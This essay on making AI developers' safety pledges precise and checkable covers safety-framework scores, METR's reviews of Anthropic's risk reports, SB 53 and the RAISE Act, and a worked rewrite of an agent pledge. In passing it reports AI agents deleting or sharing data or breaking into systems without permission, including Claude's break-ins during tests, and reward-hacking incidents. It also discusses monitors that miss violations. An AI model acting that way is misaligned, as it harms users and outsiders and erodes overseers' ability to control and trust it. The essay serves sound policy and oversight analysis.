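Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). No developer stated the risk it would tolerate in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't specify what probability of that harm it would accept. None of the developers documented a process for deciding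 how much risk to tolerate.

The study also found that no developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This seems unfair to xAI, which had a limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, but xAI has since dropped that limit.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, for a policy it has since rewritten. The median was 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores cover what companies had written, not whether the policies were wise or whether the companies followed them. A developer could therefore earn points for a precise threshold that no model will ever reach. The method also gives more credit for a number than for an admission that nobody knows the number, which matters for catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation,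 SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

The complaint about vague verbs is harder to answer. Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. A company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can't break that commitment, whatever it does.

### An outside check on "low"

Until risk estimates improve, developers will mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument as a chain of such claims, including that a severe, hidden tendency for Anthropic's models to pursue goals of their own is "very unlikely" and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that tendency exists. One reader might take these to mean 5% and 60%, which gives a 2% chance that the tendency exists and the defences fail, while another might take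 them to mean 1% and 80%, which gives 0.2%.

Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

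If Anthropic had promised to keep this risk low, METR's review would be evidence that it had kept the promise. But a risk that is low because the model is weak will rise with the next, stronger model, while good safeguards may keep it low. A developer should therefore promise to explain why it rates a risk as low, and to treat the rating as expired when those reasons no longer hold.

The developer could also promise what it will do if its reviewer rejects the grounds. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In such a case, the promise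 might require the developer to treat the threshold as crossed until it can show otherwise. That would remove some of the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described, because they would no longer make the final decision.

The reviewer needs enough information and enough freedom to report what it finds. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a later assessment, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is fair, but outsiders can't evaluate it.

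Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. He was responding to Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. METR's reviews since then are blunter than one would expect from a captured reviewer. Gyges is still right about authority, because METR can publish criticism but can't stop a model's release. A developer could partly address this by signing a multi-year contract with its evaluator that it can't end early over a finding it dislikes.

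### What a developer can promise never to do

A zero pledge makes good sense for a company's own decisions. For example, a developer could pledge that its chief executive will never suppress an unwelcome safety report, rather than set a target rate for it.

Any developer could usefully pledge not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they studied had done so. A developer could keep this pledge without building anything, whatever its rivals do. The evaluator would know if the developer broke it, and would be free to tell people.

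Breaches of a conduct pledge are easiest to see when the promised act is public. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Anyone could see on release day that the document was missing. A promise not to use customers' private conversations for training would be much harder for outsiders to check.

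A promise of "never" also becomes less reliable as more people have to keep it. A board can refuse a weapons contract with one vote, but a promise that no employee will ever look at a customer's files depends on thousands of people and their passwords, which makes it a promise about an outcome. The company would do better to promise to log every access to the files and let an outsider read the logs.

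### What the law does with wording

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether they are following their framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks too, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

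These laws make precise wording matter more. "We take biological risks seriously" is almost impossible to prove false, while "Our filters screen every conversation" is false if a single product runs without them. A prosecutor could build a case on the second statement, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

A company that can be fined for breaking its own safety commitments has a reason to make fewer of them. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main safety policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the main policy more comprehensive and scored it instead of the framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models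 used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The incentive to promise less would be weaker if the law set more of the minimum content, because a developer couldn't then avoid a duty by leaving it out.

The fines are also small, and the publicity could hurt a developer more. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue.

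Investors may have a stronger claim. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. American investors can sue over materially false statements, but courts generally dismiss suits over vague optimism, which lawyers call *puffery*, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Suppose a mining company calls safety its first priority and also reports that its injury rate fell by a fifth. If it got the lower rate by leaving out contractors without disclosing it, shareholders who lost money after an accident could prove that the figure was misleading, but they could prove very little about the company's priorities.

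A promise about the future is weaker in court than it looks, because a company that sincerely planned to pause and later changed its mind hasn't necessarily lied. A regular report of what the company has done is stronger, because it was either true or false when it was published. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its promise should therefore also commit to publishing a dated statement on whether it has kept the promise.

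### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose a developer sells agents that do office work and programming, and its website promises "agents that always respect your boundaries". A customer whose agent emptied a shared folder couldn't prove that the company had broken this promise without first establishing what counts as a boundary.

The commitment has to specify both the harm and the people affected. It could cover any task in which an agent deletes data, shares data or enters a computer system without permission. The phrase "your boundaries" covers only customers, so the new wording should add outsiders and the company's own staff. It should also cover tests, since that is when Claude's break-ins happened.

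To measure the violation rate, an outside evaluator can draw a random sample of a million tasks each quarter. An AI monitor reads them all, and people check the ones it flags. To estimate how many violations the monitor misses, the evaluator adds 100 test violations to the sample. If the monitor catches 80 of those and 48 real violations, the true rate is probably about 60 per million tasks, or about 6,000 violations in a quarter with 100 million tasks. Some customers won't let an outsider read their files, so the sample would have to come from those who agree, and their tasks may be less sensitive than other customers' tasks.

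The developer could set the limit at 30 violations per million tasks, half the present rate. It also has to decide whether sampling error should count for or against it. If it promises that the evaluator will be 95% confident that the rate is below 30, it passes only if the monitor finds 15 or fewer violations in the sample. With a true rate of 30, it would pass only about 3% of the time, and with a rate of 15, about 84% of the time. So the developer needs to aim well below its own limit. It should also cap the total at the present 6,000, because its business may grow. At 300 million tasks a quarter, a rate of 30 per million would mean 9,000 violations, so the cap would require a rate of 20.

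The developer can write "in the fourth quarter of 2027 and every quarter after that" instead of "by 2028", which would repeat Volvo's mistake of leaving people to argue over what the year meant.

The checker should be an organisation that the developer names and can't dismiss for an unwelcome result. It should publish the rate and the total within 30 days. The developer may remove customers' secrets from the checker's report, but not the figures.

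Missing the target needs to have a consequence that the company will actually accept. People would doubt a promise to shut down the whole business over 31 violations per million, just as Anthropic's own staff came to doubt the company's old promise to pause. The developer could instead promise not to release a more capable agent until a later sample passes, and to stop agents from working unattended if the estimated rate rises above its starting point of 60 per million.

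Finally, the developer will need to revise the promise as it learns more, but it may loosen the rule just when the rule starts to constrain it. To guard against this, it can reserve the right to tighten the promise at any time and require long notice for any other change. When it changes a measure, it can also report the old one alongside the new one for a year, which the FAA failed to do in 2008.

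The finished promise might read:

> Each quarter from the fourth quarter of 2027, our agents will delete data, share data or enter computer systems without permission in fewer than 30 of every million tasks, and in no more than 6,000 tasks in total. These limits cover harm to customers, outsiders and our own staff, including during tests. The evaluator named below will check a random sample of a million tasks, correct for the violations it misses, and publish the estimated rate and total within 30 days. We will count the rate limit as met only if the evaluator is 95% confident that we met it. We cannot dismiss the evaluator because of its findings. If we miss either limit, we will say so and will not release a more capable agent until a later sample passes. If the estimated rate exceeds 60 per million, we will also stop our agents from working unattended. We will give 180 days' notice and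 a public reason before loosening this commitment, and keep reporting the old figures for a year afterwards. We will never loosen it while we are missing either limit.

This wording is much longer than the original. A developer could put the original on its website, as long as it links to the longer version.

### Objections from three sides

Someone who favours zero pledges would object to the 6,000, because the developer is announcing that every quarter thousands of people may lose files or have a stranger's agent in their systems, and many of them never chose to use its product. The text also gives a company that has got down to 5,900 no reason to reduce the number further. The developer could add the Swedish rule for road designers by promising to find and fix the cause of every serious violation, even in a quarter when it meets both limits. It could also lower the limits each year. That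 deals with complacency, but the developer still can't tell someone who has lost her photographs that its commitment never allowed for losses like hers.

Someone who favours rates and risk limits would accept the allowance but object that it counts every violation equally, whether an agent deletes a duplicate spreadsheet or a hospital's patient records. In the user reports on Reward Hacking in the Wild, 41% of incidents did no real damage and 3.4% were severe. If the developer's violations were similar, its 6,000 would include about 200 severe ones. The developer could cut the total by about two-fifths by preventing only the harmless violations, without preventing any of the severe ones. It could fix this with a separate, much lower limit for severe harm. But a limit on office accidents doesn't measure the chance that an agent helps to cause a catastrophe. The developer needs a risk limit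 and a separate set of tests for that.

Supporters of safeguards raise the most practical objection, which is that the developer doesn't control what its customers ask for. If it wins a large contract with a company whose shared folders are a mess, its harm rate may rise even though the agent is the same. With a release at stake, its engineers will then start to argue with the evaluator about whether a customer who wrote "tidy this up" gave permission, as Deming would have predicted. The developer could instead promise that anything its agents delete can be recovered for 30 days, and that they can't leave a customer's own systems unless a person approves. A customer could test both promises in an afternoon, and the first would have made the shared folder recoverable.

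In this example, the safeguards would probably prevent more harm than the count, so a developer that could promise only one should choose the safeguards. But someone still has to check that they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on its contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but only in August 2026, fifteen months after it began. Testing every product weekly with a few forbidden questions could have exposed the gap much sooner.
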